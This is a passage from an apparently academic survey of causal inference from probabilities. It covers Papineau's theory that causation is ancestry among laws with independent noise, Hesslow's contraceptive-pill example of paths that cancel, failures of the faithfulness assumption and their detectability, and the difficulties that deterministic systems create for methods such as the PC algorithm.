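| SLOPE, which compares description lengths of fitted curves | 73.3% | Brogueira and Figueiredo |
| SLOPE | 77.2% | Stienstra |

The linear method does little better than guessing, presumably because few of the real relations are linear. The differences near the top of the table mean little, because the 95% confidence interval for file compression runs from 63% to 85%, and scores depend on how pairs are weighted and whether unanswered pairs count. FoundCause gets 76.5% if every pair has equal weight. SLOPE's original paper reported 82.4%, but Stienstra found that this figure leaves out pairs for which the program gave no answer.

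The best methods clearly beat chance, but it is less clear that they do so for the reason Janzing and Schölkopf gave. If their argument applies, the descriptions of the cause and the mechanism should complement each other, so that when they point in opposite directions, the one pointing the right way is usually stronger. Brogueira and Figueiredo looked for this pattern in their own method and did not find it, although each part predicted the direction fairly well by itself. Stienstra applied the file-compression method to noise-free, reversible functions, where it should not favour either direction, and found that it often did. The results depended partly on how rounding interacts with the shape of a curve.

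These scores support the claim that we can sometimes infer causal direction from two variables. They don't show that direction and distribution always match, and in the machine's case they don't.

### Papineau's laws and noise terms

The methods of Shimizu and Hoyer choose the direction in which the noise is independent. In Papineau's current theory, this independence is part of what causation is. Papineau (2022), in *The Statistical Nature of Causation*, set out a version of the theory, Papineau restated it in 2025, and Papineau (2026) develops it in a book, *Causation*. In its 2025 form it says:

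One variable causes another exactly when it is the other's ancestor in a recursive system of deterministic laws whose noise terms are independent.

Each law gives one variable as a function of others and a noise term. The system is recursive if we can list the variables so that each depends only on earlier ones and its own noise. X is an ancestor of Y if a chain of dependencies leads from X to Y. Economists and sociologists, including Herbert Simon, were already using such systems in the 1950s.

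An equation alone has no direction. We can rewrite Y = X + N as X = Y − N, which holds in exactly the same cases. But −N is not independent of Y, because N is part of Y. The laws therefore determine which values go together, and the independence of the noise terms determines which variables are causes. Papineau calls this a return to regularity theories, with a direction built into the regularities.

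The Markov condition follows. Once we fix a variable's direct causes, only its own noise term can still change it. That term is independent of the other noise terms, and the variables that are not its effects depend only on those other terms. So, given its direct causes, the variable is independent of everything except its effects. An earlier section described this theorem of Pearl's, but Papineau uses it differently. If causation just is ancestry in such a system, it's no coincidence that causal structures satisfy the Markov condition.

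Faithfulness does not follow. In the engine whose friction heats it exactly as much as its cooler cools it, the laws still connect running to temperature by two routes. Running is therefore an ancestor of temperature, and a cause of it, even though the two are independent. The two effects cancel only if their coefficients match exactly, and nothing in the laws normally makes them match. This explains why researchers can usually rely on faithfulness and why it can fail. Papineau's earlier definition in terms of correlations did not allow for such exceptions.

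The laws also help determine whether Jane Doe's smoking caused her cancer. We keep every factor that does not depend on her smoking as it actually was, suppose she didn't smoke, and check whether she would still get cancer under the laws. The question is harder if asbestos would have caused the cancer anyway, and Papineau looks to existing work on causal models for an answer.

### Independent noise in any order

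Inferring causal direction from two variables faces a serious difficulty, because equations can be found in both directions. In their textbook *Elements of Causal Inference* (2017), Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf state that for any joint distribution of two variables X and Y, some equation gives Y as a function of X and an independent noise term. The same result applies with X and Y swapped, so the existence of such an equation doesn't show which variable is the cause.

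We can construct such an equation for the weather stations. Compare each station with all the others that have the same temperature, and let R be the percentage of them at lower altitudes. At every temperature the values of R are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so R is independent of temperature. Temperature and R together determine altitude:

altitude = g(temperature, R)

This is a deterministic equation with independent noise. If it counts as a law, Papineau's theory implies that temperature causes altitude.

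Hoyer's method excludes the equation because R is not simply an added term. Papineau cannot exclude it on those grounds, since he allows laws of any form and considers this a merit of the theory. He knows that the simple version of the theory fails for normal variables. He has three replies for these and other misleading systems, all introduced in the discussion of the season graphs, and each needs a closer look.

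### Larger systems

One reply is that misleading systems do not fit into larger ones. In 2022 Papineau added the requirement that a causal system be expandable, meaning that for any further correlated variables, some larger system contains both the original system and the new variables and still has independent noise terms.

In one example, anxiety and weight independently cause hypertension. All three variables are normally distributed, so the equations for anxiety and hypertension alone work in both directions. Papineau argues that including weight as a third variable settles the direction, because weight correlates with hypertension but not with anxiety, and only the true direction is consistent with this.

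But a system with the wrong causal direction can generate the same probabilities and also have independent noise terms. One example is the system that only faithfulness excluded earlier, in which hypertension causes both anxiety and weight and the influences cancel.

Papineau (2021), in *The Causal Structure of Reality*, notices the problem in a footnote. He proposes rejecting an expansion that depends on cancelling influences if another expansion does not. This brings a form of faithfulness back into the definition as a tie-breaker. Papineau thinks this is harmless because, if the system with cancelling influences were true, no rival would have independent noise. But for normally distributed variables, a rival always does. If hypertension really caused anxiety and weight in this way, H = W + A + noise would still fit with independent noise, and for these three variables the amended definition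 would wrongly select it.

The difficulty arises for all continuous variables, not only normally distributed ones. We can list any number of them in any order, and let each variable's noise term be its rank among cases that agree on everything earlier in the list. These noise terms are always independent of one another. So if every equation could be a law, any system could be expanded, and the requirement would exclude nothing. Papineau therefore has to rely mainly on his other replies.

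### Laws, and large and small quantities

Another reply is that some misleading equations are not genuine laws. This is plausible for the equation with R. A station's rank depends on which other stations exist, so building more of them in the mountains would change the equation. The relation that gives temperature from altitude would stay the same. Papineau makes the related claim that structural equations usually hold in a wider range of circumstances than the correlations they produce.

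Stability cannot be the whole test, though. Suppose the weather service closes half of its coldest stations, chosen at random. Among the stations that remain, the distribution of altitudes at each temperature is the same as before, but the distribution of temperatures at some altitudes has changed. Now the stable equation is the one that runs from temperature to altitude. A reduction can't rule out this case by saying that closing cold stations only selects among existing cases, whereas building mountain stations changes how altitudes come about, because that distinction is itself causal.

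Papineau could appeal to a general account of laws instead. On a best-system account, the equation with R would probably not be a law, because R is so artificial. Like the attempt to define causation by simplicity, this answer needs a non-causal account of which quantities are natural. But Papineau deliberately takes no position on what laws are, and means his theory to be compatible both with best-system accounts and with the view that laws come from the dispositions of things. If a disposition is a power to cause something, the dispositional view puts causation back into the laws.

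The remaining reply is that some misleading systems fail to separate macroscopic from microscopic quantities. In Papineau's systems, the main variables are usually macroscopic, and the noise terms include enough microscopic detail to make the laws deterministic. R does not look like microscopic detail, since we defined it from altitudes and temperatures, but the noise in the true equation also includes macroscopic factors such as cloud cover. Papineau suggests that we might identify the proper macroscopic quantities as those that show lawlike behaviour. If so, this reply also depends on knowing what counts as a law.

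So the replies need not bring causal notions back, but whether they do depends on an account of laws that Papineau leaves to others. Even so, he attempts more than most philosophers who use structural equations. According to McDonald, they usually treat the equations as asymmetric from the start, whereas Papineau tries to explain where the asymmetry comes from.

If he succeeds, causation reduces to laws and independent sources of variation, and its direction still comes from probabilistic independence. But this independence holds among noise terms that researchers seldom measure, and it indicates a direction only in combination with the laws. Conditional independence among the measured variables is evidence of a system of laws and noise terms, but different systems can produce the same pattern of conditional independence.

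Papineau's theory also has a surprising consequence for a world that contains only two perfectly hard balls, one of which hits the other and sets it moving. This world has no independent sources of variation, so the theory implies that the collision is not a case of causation. Papineau accepts that we can conceive of causation there, but says it is impossible. He presents the theory as a discovery about what causation is, not as an analysis of the concept. Anyone who is more confident that the collision is causal than that the theory is true will count this consequence against the theory.

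### The direction of time

Papineau's theory does not mention time, so it has to explain why causes come before their effects. Part of the explanation comes from statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of heat and gases from the motion of molecules. If someone opens a bottle of gas, the gas spreads through the room, although the laws that govern the molecules work equally well in reverse. Papineau, drawing on the philosopher David Wallace, points out that the standard explanations of this spreading combine deterministic equations with probabilistically independent microscopic initial conditions. The molecules' final positions and velocities, however, must be related in a very exact way, because the gas would return to the bottle if we could reverse every molecule's velocity.

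On Papineau's theory, causal systems have nearly the same structure. Since processes like the spreading of gas are everywhere, he concludes that systems of laws with independent noise are probably everywhere too. He also concludes that causation depends on macroscopic patterns, and that we miss it if we describe the world only with fundamental physics.

Papineau's theory can then explain a fact that David Lewis used to account for the direction of causation. A past event usually leaves many separate traces, while future events leave hardly any in the present. The theory implies that the effects of a common cause normally correlate, so several of them can each indicate that it happened, whereas the causes of a common effect need not correlate. Reichenbach hoped to derive the direction of time from a similar asymmetry of forks, but Papineau derives the asymmetry from the independence of the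 noise terms.

That does not explain why the independent terms come first. In 2022 Papineau traced them to quantum events, in which a system interacts with its surroundings and one of several possible outcomes appears. Most of these events happen in unconnected places, so their outcomes are independent. Each outcome appears only after the interaction.

This doesn't yet show that an outcome can't influence earlier events. Papineau thinks the best answer comes from Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Before the branches divide, no single outcome is part of the world, so no law could make earlier events depend on one outcome and not the others. On interpretations with only one outcome, Papineau doubts that we can rule out backward influence without assuming that it never happens.

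## Contraceptive pills and thrombosis: causes that leave no correlation

On Papineau's current theory, a cause can be independent of its effect, because laws may connect the two along paths that cancel out. The philosopher Germund Hesslow described the best-known example in 1976. Contraceptive pills promote thrombosis, the formation of blood clots in veins. But they also prevent pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis. If the two influences balance exactly, women who take the pill get clots just as often as women who don't.

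Suppose, with numbers far larger than the real ones, that the pill directly raises the chance of thrombosis by 0.2, that it lowers the chance of pregnancy by 0.5, and that pregnancy raises the chance of thrombosis by 0.4. The total effect of the pill is the direct effect plus the product of the other two:

0.2 + (−0.5 × 0.4) = 0

If 60% of women who don't take the pill become pregnant, and 5% of women who neither take it nor become pregnant get clots, the figures are:

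| | Become pregnant | Thrombosis if pregnant | Thrombosis if not pregnant | Thrombosis overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 10% | 65% | 25% | 29% |
| No pill | 60% | 45% | 5% | 29% |

The pill adds 20 percentage points to the risk in both groups, but makes no difference overall.

The independence of pill and thrombosis is the only one among the three variables. The PC algorithm therefore removes the line between them. Since it did not need to hold pregnancy fixed to make them independent, it treats pregnancy as a collider:

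pill → pregnancy ← thrombosis

This graph fits the probabilities perfectly. Read causally, it implies that blood clots make women pregnant, raising the chance from 46% to 93% among those who don't take the pill. It also implies that the pill has no effect on clots. A woman who cannot become pregnant might conclude that the pill is safe for her, when it would raise her risk of a clot from 5% to 25%.

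Spohn's definition avoids this mistake because it takes causal direction from the time order and does not assume faithfulness. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, make the same point about linear systems. When researchers know the order of the variables, they only need to test whether each coefficient is zero, and faithfulness does not matter. Hesslow's case therefore threatens reductions that try to infer causal direction from the independencies, but not Spohn's.

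### The measure-zero argument

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation almost never happens. Let a be the direct effect of the pill on thrombosis, b its effect on pregnancy, and c the effect of pregnancy on thrombosis. The influences cancel when

a + bc = 0

If each coefficient can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the possible combinations fill a cube, and those that satisfy the equation form a curved surface inside it. The surface has zero volume, or "measure zero", so if we draw the coefficients at random from any smooth distribution over the cube, the probability of exact cancellation is zero. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved a general version of this result for linear systems.

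Cartwright replies that the proof doesn't show how real coefficients arise. The pill's effects were not drawn at random from a cube. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, draws a comparison with fractions, which also have measure zero among the real numbers. A number drawn at random from the number line would almost certainly not be a fraction, but people use fractions all the time because they don't pick their numbers at random.

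Weinberger suggests instead defending faithfulness by appealing to general modelling assumptions that are reasonable in a particular context. This defence doesn't depend on how often faithfulness fails, but it doesn't rule out failures.

### Systems that keep something constant

Some systems exist to make influences cancel. Suppose a rise in oil prices pushes inflation up, and the central bank responds by raising interest rates, which pushes inflation down. If the bank offsets the effect exactly, inflation will not correlate with oil prices. The graph has the same shape as Hesslow's, with oil prices in place of the pill and interest rates in place of pregnancy, but here the cancellation is no coincidence, because the bank is trying to bring it about. The economist Kevin Hoover has discussed this kind of cancellation in monetary policy.

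A room with a thermostat is a similar case. Cold weather cools the room but also makes the furnace run, so indoor temperature may barely correlate with outdoor temperature.

Andersen argues that evolution produces many such systems, and gives the example of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the salinity of the water changes with the tides and seasons. The slugs can seal themselves off from the water, and two kinds of pump in their muscle cells together regulate the balance of sodium and potassium. As a result, Andersen says, the salinity inside a slug is independent of the salinity outside, over the range it normally encounters. Even if the strengths of these mechanisms were once random, slugs with badly matched mechanisms would have died, leaving mostly slugs with well-matched mechanisms.

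This is a good reason to expect influences that nearly cancel, but a weaker reason to expect exact cancellation, because a slug whose pumps are out of balance by a millionth will also survive. Natural selection may bring the coefficients close to values at which the influences cancel without making any of them cancel exactly. The physiological study that Andersen quotes found that the concentrations of both ions in muscle cells fell at low salinity and rose at high salinity, so the regulation was imperfect.

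Andersen answers that researchers who don't already know the causal graph cannot tell the difference. The imbalance may be smaller than their measurement error. They may also measure too slowly. If a system returns to equilibrium within 50 milliseconds and an instrument takes a reading every 500, the disturbance will be over before the next reading. Or the system may oscillate around its target at the same rate as the instrument takes readings, so every reading falls at the same point in the cycle.

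Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees that such failures should be widespread, but distinguishes them from Hesslow's cancelling paths. Weinberger's example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by letting in less steam when the engine speeds up. Weinberger argues that failures of this kind don't prevent causal inference, because models at different time scales can each represent the causal relations and independencies correctly. For instance, a model of the first few seconds after a disturbance can include changes that no longer appear in a long-run model.

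### Close to cancelling

Now suppose the direct effect of the pill is 0.21 instead of 0.2. Faithfulness holds, because 30% of women on the pill get clots, against 29% of the others. But a study with 1,000 women in each group would have only about an 8% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. In most such studies, the PC algorithm would still draw the arrow from thrombosis to pregnancy. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 33,000 women in each group.

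However large the study, some imbalance is too small for it to detect. This idea underlies a 2003 impossibility result by James Robins and colleagues, which distinguishes two kinds of consistency. A method is pointwise consistent if, whatever the truth is, its chance of error goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if the largest chance of error over all possible truths also goes to zero. Only uniform consistency lets researchers choose in advance a sample size that keeps their chance of error below, say, 5%, whatever the truth is. Robins and colleagues proved that under the Markov and faithfulness conditions, causal inference from observational data can be pointwise but not uniformly consistent. Faithfulness rules out exact cancellation but allows systems arbitrarily close to it.

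Zhang and Spirtes (2003) therefore proposed a stronger assumption in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*. A distribution is λ-strong-faithful if every partial correlation that the graph does not require to be zero is larger than λ in absolute value. With a fixed number of variables, the PC algorithm is uniformly consistent if λ is roughly 1/√n, where n is the sample size. For a sample of 10,000 people, λ would be roughly 0.01.

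Near-cancellation, unlike exact cancellation, takes up volume in the cube because it fills a thin layer around the surface. If the coefficients are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and each noise term has variance 1, the correlation between the first and last variables is within 0.01 of zero about 1% of the time, and within 0.1 of zero about 11.5% of the time. Three variables give six such surfaces, one for each correlation or partial correlation that could vanish. More variables and arrows add more surfaces, many of them more sharply curved and therefore larger. Uhler and colleagues prove bounds on the total volume of the layers and conclude that it can be "surprisingly large" even with ten variables, an average of two neighbours each, and a threshold λ as low as 0.01.

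Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, found the same pattern in nonlinear systems generated with randomly initialised neural networks. Among systems with sparse six-variable graphs, only about half were strong-faithful for λ = 0.03, and only 20% for λ = 0.1. They then tested how well neural networks could recover five-variable graphs. To favour the method, they tried all possible graphs and used the same kind of network that had generated the data. It found the right graph, up to Markov equivalence, for 34 of 90 datasets with 2,500 samples and for 35 with 8,000. Even then, almost a quarter of the edges were wrong on average. The datasets that needed 8,000 samples all had an estimated λ below 0.05, while those that needed only 20 had values around 0.2.

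These volumes and percentages depend on how the coefficients were drawn, so Cartwright's objection applies to them too. They don't measure how often near-cancellation occurs in medicine or economics. But anyone who dismisses exact cancellation by assuming random coefficients has to accept that near-cancellation is common under the same assumption.

### Which failures researchers can detect

In *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (2008), Zhang and Spirtes asked when a failure of faithfulness can be detected from the probabilities alone, assuming that the Markov condition holds. A failure is detectable if the probabilities are not faithful to any graph, and undetectable if they are faithful to a false one. The failure in Hesslow's three-variable case is undetectable because the probabilities are faithful to the graph in which clots cause pregnancy.

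Suppose that researchers also measure a clotting chemical in the blood, and that the pill affects thrombosis only through this chemical and pregnancy:

pill → chemical → thrombosis

pill → pregnancy → thrombosis

If the two paths cancel, the pill and thrombosis are independent both when nothing is held fixed and when the chemical and pregnancy are held fixed together. So pregnancy belongs to one set that separates them but not to another. This could not happen in a faithful graph, where pregnancy would belong to either every separating set or none. The researchers can therefore tell that something is wrong, even if they don't know the true graph.

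The PC algorithm misses this because it stops at the first separating set it finds. Conservative PC, a modified version, checks for others and leaves the directions undecided where the sets conflict. In simulations that Zhang and Spirtes report, it ran almost as fast as the original and was significantly more accurate, even when faithfulness held. With limited data, it also leaves directions undecided when effects nearly cancel.

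Conservative PC requires only the part of the faithfulness condition that Zhang and Spirtes call adjacency-faithfulness, which says that two variables joined by an arrow must be dependent whatever other variables are held fixed. If that holds, researchers can detect any other failure of faithfulness that would cause the PC algorithm to get the direction of an arrow wrong.

One such failure involves no cancellation. In an example from the philosopher Michael McDermott, a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so the terrorist presses the detonator with the left hand instead. The bite affects which hand presses the detonator, and pressing the detonator affects whether the bomb explodes, but the bite makes no difference to the explosion. The measure-zero argument doesn't apply, because the independence comes from our choice of variables. But the failure is detectable, because the bite and the explosion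 are independent both unconditionally and conditional on how the detonator was pressed.

Zhang and Spirtes also prove that, under the Markov and minimality conditions, every undetectable failure involves a triangle, which is three variables with an arrow between each pair. Triangle-faithfulness, the assumption that no such failure occurs in a triangle, is even weaker than adjacency-faithfulness. In Hesslow's case, we can remove the triangle by measuring an intermediate variable on either path, such as the speed of blood flow, which lies on the path from pregnancy to thrombosis.

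Zhang and Spirtes's theorem also implies that the failure in the sea slugs is detectable if the graph of the two ion pumps contains no triangle and researchers have measured the relevant variables. Andersen suggests the opposite, remarking that the graph lacks the triangular form that Zhang and Spirtes's methods could detect. A triangle may appear, however, if researchers measure only external salinity, internal salinity and one of the pumps.

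Zhalama, Zhang and Mayer made the PC algorithm more robust to failures of adjacency-faithfulness by combining it with methods that score whole graphs. *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery* (2026) uses Zhang and Spirtes's theorem to show that any rival graph that explains an independence by cancellation must contain a triangle of this kind. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) examines several variables jointly, which can reveal dependencies that pairwise tests miss in small samples. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) recommends moving away from exact tests of independence and considers another kind of cancellation, in which differences at separate levels of a hidden variable add up to zero.

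### Papineau's change of mind

Researchers need to know how often influences cancel or nearly cancel, and whether they can detect it. The mere possibility of exact cancellation would threaten the reductive thesis, however rarely it happened. Near-cancellation does not threaten the thesis, because it still leaves a weak dependence.

Papineau has given both answers to this question. In *Metaphysics over Methodology* (2001), he argued that the reduction survives, using the example of cola, which causes weight gain but might also make people exercise exactly enough to cancel it out. He had earlier suggested that further variables would correct the mistake. In Hesslow's case, long flights might correlate with thrombosis but not with pregnancy, which would count against thrombosis causing pregnancy. Hausman objected that the pill and thrombosis would remain independent however many variables one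 added, so causes would still not always correlate with their effects. A reductionist could adopt the rule of assuming as few such failures as possible. Papineau agreed that this is sensible advice for researchers but an unlikely account of what causation is.

So in 2001 Papineau looked for smaller variables instead of more distant ones. Many microscopic events lie between the pill and the clot, and their probabilities may reveal both paths. One objection is that influences could cancel at that level too. Papineau replied that this cannot continue at every finer level. At the lowest level, he argued, causal order is just the pattern of correlations, so the correlations cannot misrepresent it. If there is no lowest level, the true order is the one that no finer level overturns. He compared the objection to a student's complaint that Hume leaves out the mechanisms connecting causes to their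 effects. A follower of Hume can answer that the links within each mechanism are themselves regularities.

This reply is consistent but has a strange consequence. In another world, three basic quantities might be related as the pill, pregnancy and thrombosis are in our example. If the first quantity's direct effect on the third is 0.19 or 0.21, there are no independencies, and six graphs fit, including the true one. If it is exactly 0.20, the only faithful graph is the false one, in which the third quantity causes the second. On the 2001 view, a tiny change in this effect would therefore determine the direction of causation between the second and third quantities. A reductionist can accept this result, but saving the theory seems to be the only reason to do so.

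In his 2025 paper, Papineau concludes from the same kind of case that the reduction fails. He says that exact cancellation would be a freak occurrence but does not seem impossible, whereas a reductionist has to say that it is impossible. He now thinks that causal structures "lie deeper than the correlations", and proposes that they consist of laws with independent noise terms. In 2001 he had denied that anything of a different kind lay beneath the probabilities.

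The 2025 paper does not discuss the argument about the lowest level. But Papineau's current theory makes causation depend on macroscopic patterns, which would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the lowest level fixes causal order. Even in 2001 he conceded that causal order becomes unclear in purely quantum situations.

His new theory handles Hesslow's case only if the laws exclude the false graph, because that graph can also have independent noise terms. This case therefore raises the same difficulty about laws as the weather-station example.

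### Does interventionism escape?

In a randomised trial of the pill, 29% of each group would develop thrombosis. But if the experimenters also held pregnancy fixed, the pill would raise women's risk by 20 percentage points. On Woodward's definitions, the pill is therefore a contributing cause of thrombosis but not a total cause, as in the engine example where friction and cooling balance.

Interventions on pregnancy would also show that the graph is false. Suppose half of all women take the pill. Preventing every pregnancy by other means, without otherwise affecting clots, would then lower the rate of thrombosis from 29% to 15%. According to the false graph, the rate would stay at 29%. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) proposes weakening the faithfulness assumption by relying on interventions alone. In this example, however, at least one intervention must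 be on pregnancy, because changing only the pill would not reveal the effect.

Michael Strevens argued in an exchange with Woodward in 2007 and 2008 that this does not remove the problem. As Papineau summarises the objection, Woodward explains everything in terms of interventions, so he always has to assume that the effects of some interventions do not cancel out. In Hesslow's case, for example, Woodward can count pregnancy as a link in the chain from the pill to thrombosis only if an intervention on pregnancy changes the risk of thrombosis. But pregnancy might raise the levels of one chemical that promotes clots and another that prevents them, with no overall effect. The intervention would then not change the risk unless someone also held one of the chemicals fixed. Either chemical could in turn act along two paths that cancel out.

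An interventionist could say that X causes Y if X is a contributing cause of Y relative to some set of variables. This avoids having to find a single correct set, but it assumes that finer variables would eventually reveal every hidden influence. Papineau's 2001 defence relied on a similar assumption about probabilities. In *Direct Cause*, Eberhardt describes a causal relation for which no intervention meets the usual interventionist standard, and argues that every way of changing the standard loses an attractive feature of the account.

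Papineau is not surprised that a theory based on correlations, even correlations under interventions, has this problem. But the problem is less serious for Woodward than for a reductionist. The reduction implies that clots cause pregnancy in Hesslow's case, whereas Woodward's account implies that they don't, as long as the relevant interventions have their normal effects. Since Woodward doesn't claim to define causation without causal terms, he can treat the absence of further cancellation as another causal assumption, which researchers can test by intervening on finer variables.

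## Two coins and a bell: deterministic systems

A cause can also be independent of its effect when there are no paths to cancel. In an example of Pearl's, someone tosses two coins, and a bell rings if they land the same way up. The coins completely determine whether the bell rings. The table gives the probabilities if both coins are fair, and if each has a 60% chance of landing heads:

| First coin | Second coin | Bell | Fair coins | 60% heads |
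|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | rings | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| heads | tails | silent | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| tails | heads | silent | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| tails | tails | rings | 0.25 | 0.16 |

With fair coins, the bell has a one-half chance of ringing given the result of either coin alone. The coins are also independent of each other, so every pair of variables is independent. But any two are dependent given the third. For instance, if the bell rang, heads on one coin means heads on the other.

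Three graphs fit these probabilities equally well:

first coin → bell ← second coin

first coin → second coin ← bell

second coin → first coin ← bell

Each graph has two arrows, satisfies the Markov and minimality conditions, and entails only that its two causes are independent. If the middle graph were true, the second coin would land the same way as the first when the bell rang and the opposite way when it didn't.

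The PC algorithm removes the line between any two independent variables, so it removes all three lines and finds no causal links. No graph is faithful to these probabilities. A faithful graph could not have any arrows, since every pair is independent, but a graph without arrows entails that each pair stays independent given the third variable, which is false here. Researchers can therefore detect that faithfulness has failed, but they cannot tell which graph is true.

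Time order settles the question. On Spohn's definition, both coins are direct causes of the bell, because they land before it rings and the bell still depends on each coin given the other. An experiment would also settle it. If the middle graph were true, the coins would always match when someone rang the bell by hand, but in fact they would match half the time. The experimenter would have to look at both coins, because each would land heads half the time whether or not that graph were true.

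With the 60% coins, the bell rings on 60% of tosses when the first coin lands heads and on 40% when it lands tails. The bell depends on the second coin in the same way. The coins are now the only independent pair, so of the three graphs, only the true one still fits. Ruling out the other two requires both coins to be biased. If only the first coin is biased, it remains independent of the bell, because a fair second coin matches it half the time. The graph in which the first coin and the bell cause the second coin therefore still fits.

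Some people need exactly fair coins, though a reductionist might dismiss them as a freak case, like exactly cancelling paths. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a message combined with random bits, where each bit of the message flips if the matching random bit is 1. This is a well-known cipher, the one-time pad. If the random bits are fair, the coded text is independent of the message, which is the purpose of the cipher.

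*Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013) describes a contest in which two fair coins win a prize if they match. Neither coin alone gives any information about the prize, but Shachter warns against concluding that the two together give none.

### A lever and a railway signal

Biasing the coins solves the problem of the bell, but determinism also causes trouble that no bias can remove. Suppose that a lever always sets a railway signal to red or green, and that 95% of trains stop at red and 5% stop at green:

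lever → signal → train

Once we know the colour of the signal, the lever tells us nothing more about whether the train stops. But once we know the position of the lever, the signal tells us nothing more either, because we already know its colour. The same probabilities fit a graph in which the lever works the brakes directly and the signal is a by-product:

signal ← lever → train

So independence cannot show whether the lever or the signal is the nearer cause. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023) discuss a chain of this kind in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, and point out that the PC algorithm removes both lines leading to the last variable. In our example, it would leave the train unconnected, although whether a train stops correlates strongly with both the lever and the signal.

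Time order doesn't help here. Like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, the lever and the signal carry the same information, so Spohn's definition doesn't pick out a single smallest set of earlier variables. His claim that there is always exactly one such set depends on a principle called intersection: if A is independent of B given C, and independent of C given B, then A is independent of B and C together. Probabilities always obey this principle if every combination of values has positive probability, a condition that Pearl's 1988 theorem about time order requires. In this case, the combination of the lever at "stop" and a green signal has probability zero, and the principle fails.

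We can learn more from the lever if its relation to the signal is not one-to-one. Suppose it has three positions, two of which turn the signal red. If the lever worked the brakes directly, we would expect those two positions to have at least slightly different effects. If trains respond to both in the same way, the signal is probably the nearer cause. This inference is reasonable, but it again assumes that the matching response is not a coincidence.

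### A separation rule for determined variables

Ordinary d-separation misses some of the independencies that determinism produces. In *Causal Networks* (2013, first published in 1988), Verma and Pearl describe an extension for graphs that mark which variables are deterministic functions of their direct causes. Its later form is called D-separation, with a capital D.

A set Z determines a variable if the variable is in Z, or if it is a deterministic function of its direct causes and Z determines all of them. D-separation works like d-separation, except that a variable that is not a collider can block a path without being in Z, as long as Z determines it. This includes the variables at the ends of the path. Once we know the values of the variables that determine another variable, there is, as *Exploiting Functional Dependencies in Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) puts it, "no room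 for further influence" on our beliefs about it. According to Shachter, the rule finds every independence that follows from the graph and from knowing which variables are deterministic.

In the chain, the lever determines the signal, so the lever D-separates the signal from the train. The signal separates the lever from the train by ordinary d-separation, so the extended rule gives both independencies. It gives only one for the graph in which the lever works the brakes. The rule allows inference from causes to the effects they determine, but not from effects back to causes, so it leaves out the fact that a red signal reveals the position of the lever. Someone who applied the rule without noticing this would wrongly conclude that the probabilities favour the chain.

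The rule starts from a known graph, but researchers usually have to find it. Clark Glymour addressed this problem in a 2007 chapter, *Learning the Structure of Deterministic Systems*. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several other attempts. Some researchers remove the determined variables before they start. Others add tests for determinism, for example by checking whether any uncertainty about a variable remains once other variables are known.

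When deciding which lines to remove, a program that detects determinism can ignore any independence that determinism alone would produce. With the lever and the signal, it would keep both lines to the train. That is better than removing both, but it leaves open which is the nearer cause. According to the 2021 review, the earlier methods at best recover a class of equivalent graphs, as ordinary causal discovery does.

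### A source of variation for each variable

These failures occur because a variable's measured causes completely determine it, so it can't vary while they stay the same. These methods rely on that variation to identify what the variable does. In the hypertension example, a gene made anxiety vary in this way, and random cloud seeding did the same for rain.

We can see the difference by giving the bell a battery that is flat on one toss in ten, independently of the coins. The coins are fair again, and all three original pairs are still independent. But suppose we also record the state of the battery, and consider this graph:

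first coin → second coin ← bell ← battery

This graph implies that once we know how the first coin landed and whether the bell rang, knowing whether the battery works doesn't help us predict the second coin. That is false, because if the bell is silent and the battery works, the coins must differ, but if the battery is flat, they may match. The graph therefore needs a fourth arrow, from the battery to the second coin. The true graph needs only three, from the battery and the two coins to the bell, so the rule of preferring the graph with the fewest arrows now selects the true one.

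The signal example needs a similar change. Suppose that a relay fails 1% of the time, independently of the lever, and that the signal then turns red regardless of the lever's position. Nobody records the relay. The signal is now sometimes red while the lever is at "go", and 95% of trains stop in those cases. So the signal makes a difference even when we hold the lever fixed, and the PC algorithm keeps the line from the signal to the train. It correctly removes the line from the lever to the train.

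This takes a lot of data. If the lever is at "go" half the time, only about 50 of every 10,000 trains will show the difference. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* treats determinism as the extreme case of a practical problem for methods that rely on independence.

Now suppose that researchers start recording the relay. The lever and the relay together determine the signal, so the signal is independent of the train given both, and the PC algorithm removes the line between them. Measuring an additional cause has made the result worse. (The true graph still has the fewest arrows, so a method that counts arrows would find it.)

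Hidden causes like the unrecorded relay supply the variation that these methods need. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines call a deterministic system pseudo-indeterministic if such causes make it look random.

This answer is satisfactory for researchers, who never measure everything. It is more awkward for reductionists, who have usually replied to misleading correlations by adding more variables. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the complete state of the world at nine o'clock determines everything that happens later, and so does the state at one minute past nine. Given either state, later events are independent of everything else. So if a net contains complete states, we cannot tell from independencies which is the nearer cause, just as we could not with the lever and the signal.

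The reductionist has to include enough variables to capture the common causes, but leave out enough to preserve some noise. These aims are compatible because the reductionist can safely leave out an independent factor that affects only one variable. But "affects only one variable" is a causal condition, and a reduction would have to express it in non-causal terms. Papineau tries to do so with deterministic laws and independent noise terms.

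### Ranks instead of probabilities

Spohn, who doubts that hidden noise is the right foundation, has proposed ranking functions as a deterministic counterpart to probabilities. A ranking function assigns each possibility a whole number that represents how firmly someone disbelieves it. Rank 0 means that the person doesn't disbelieve it at all, and at least one possibility must have this rank. A proposition has the rank of the least disbelieved possibility in which it is true. Conditional ranks come from subtraction:

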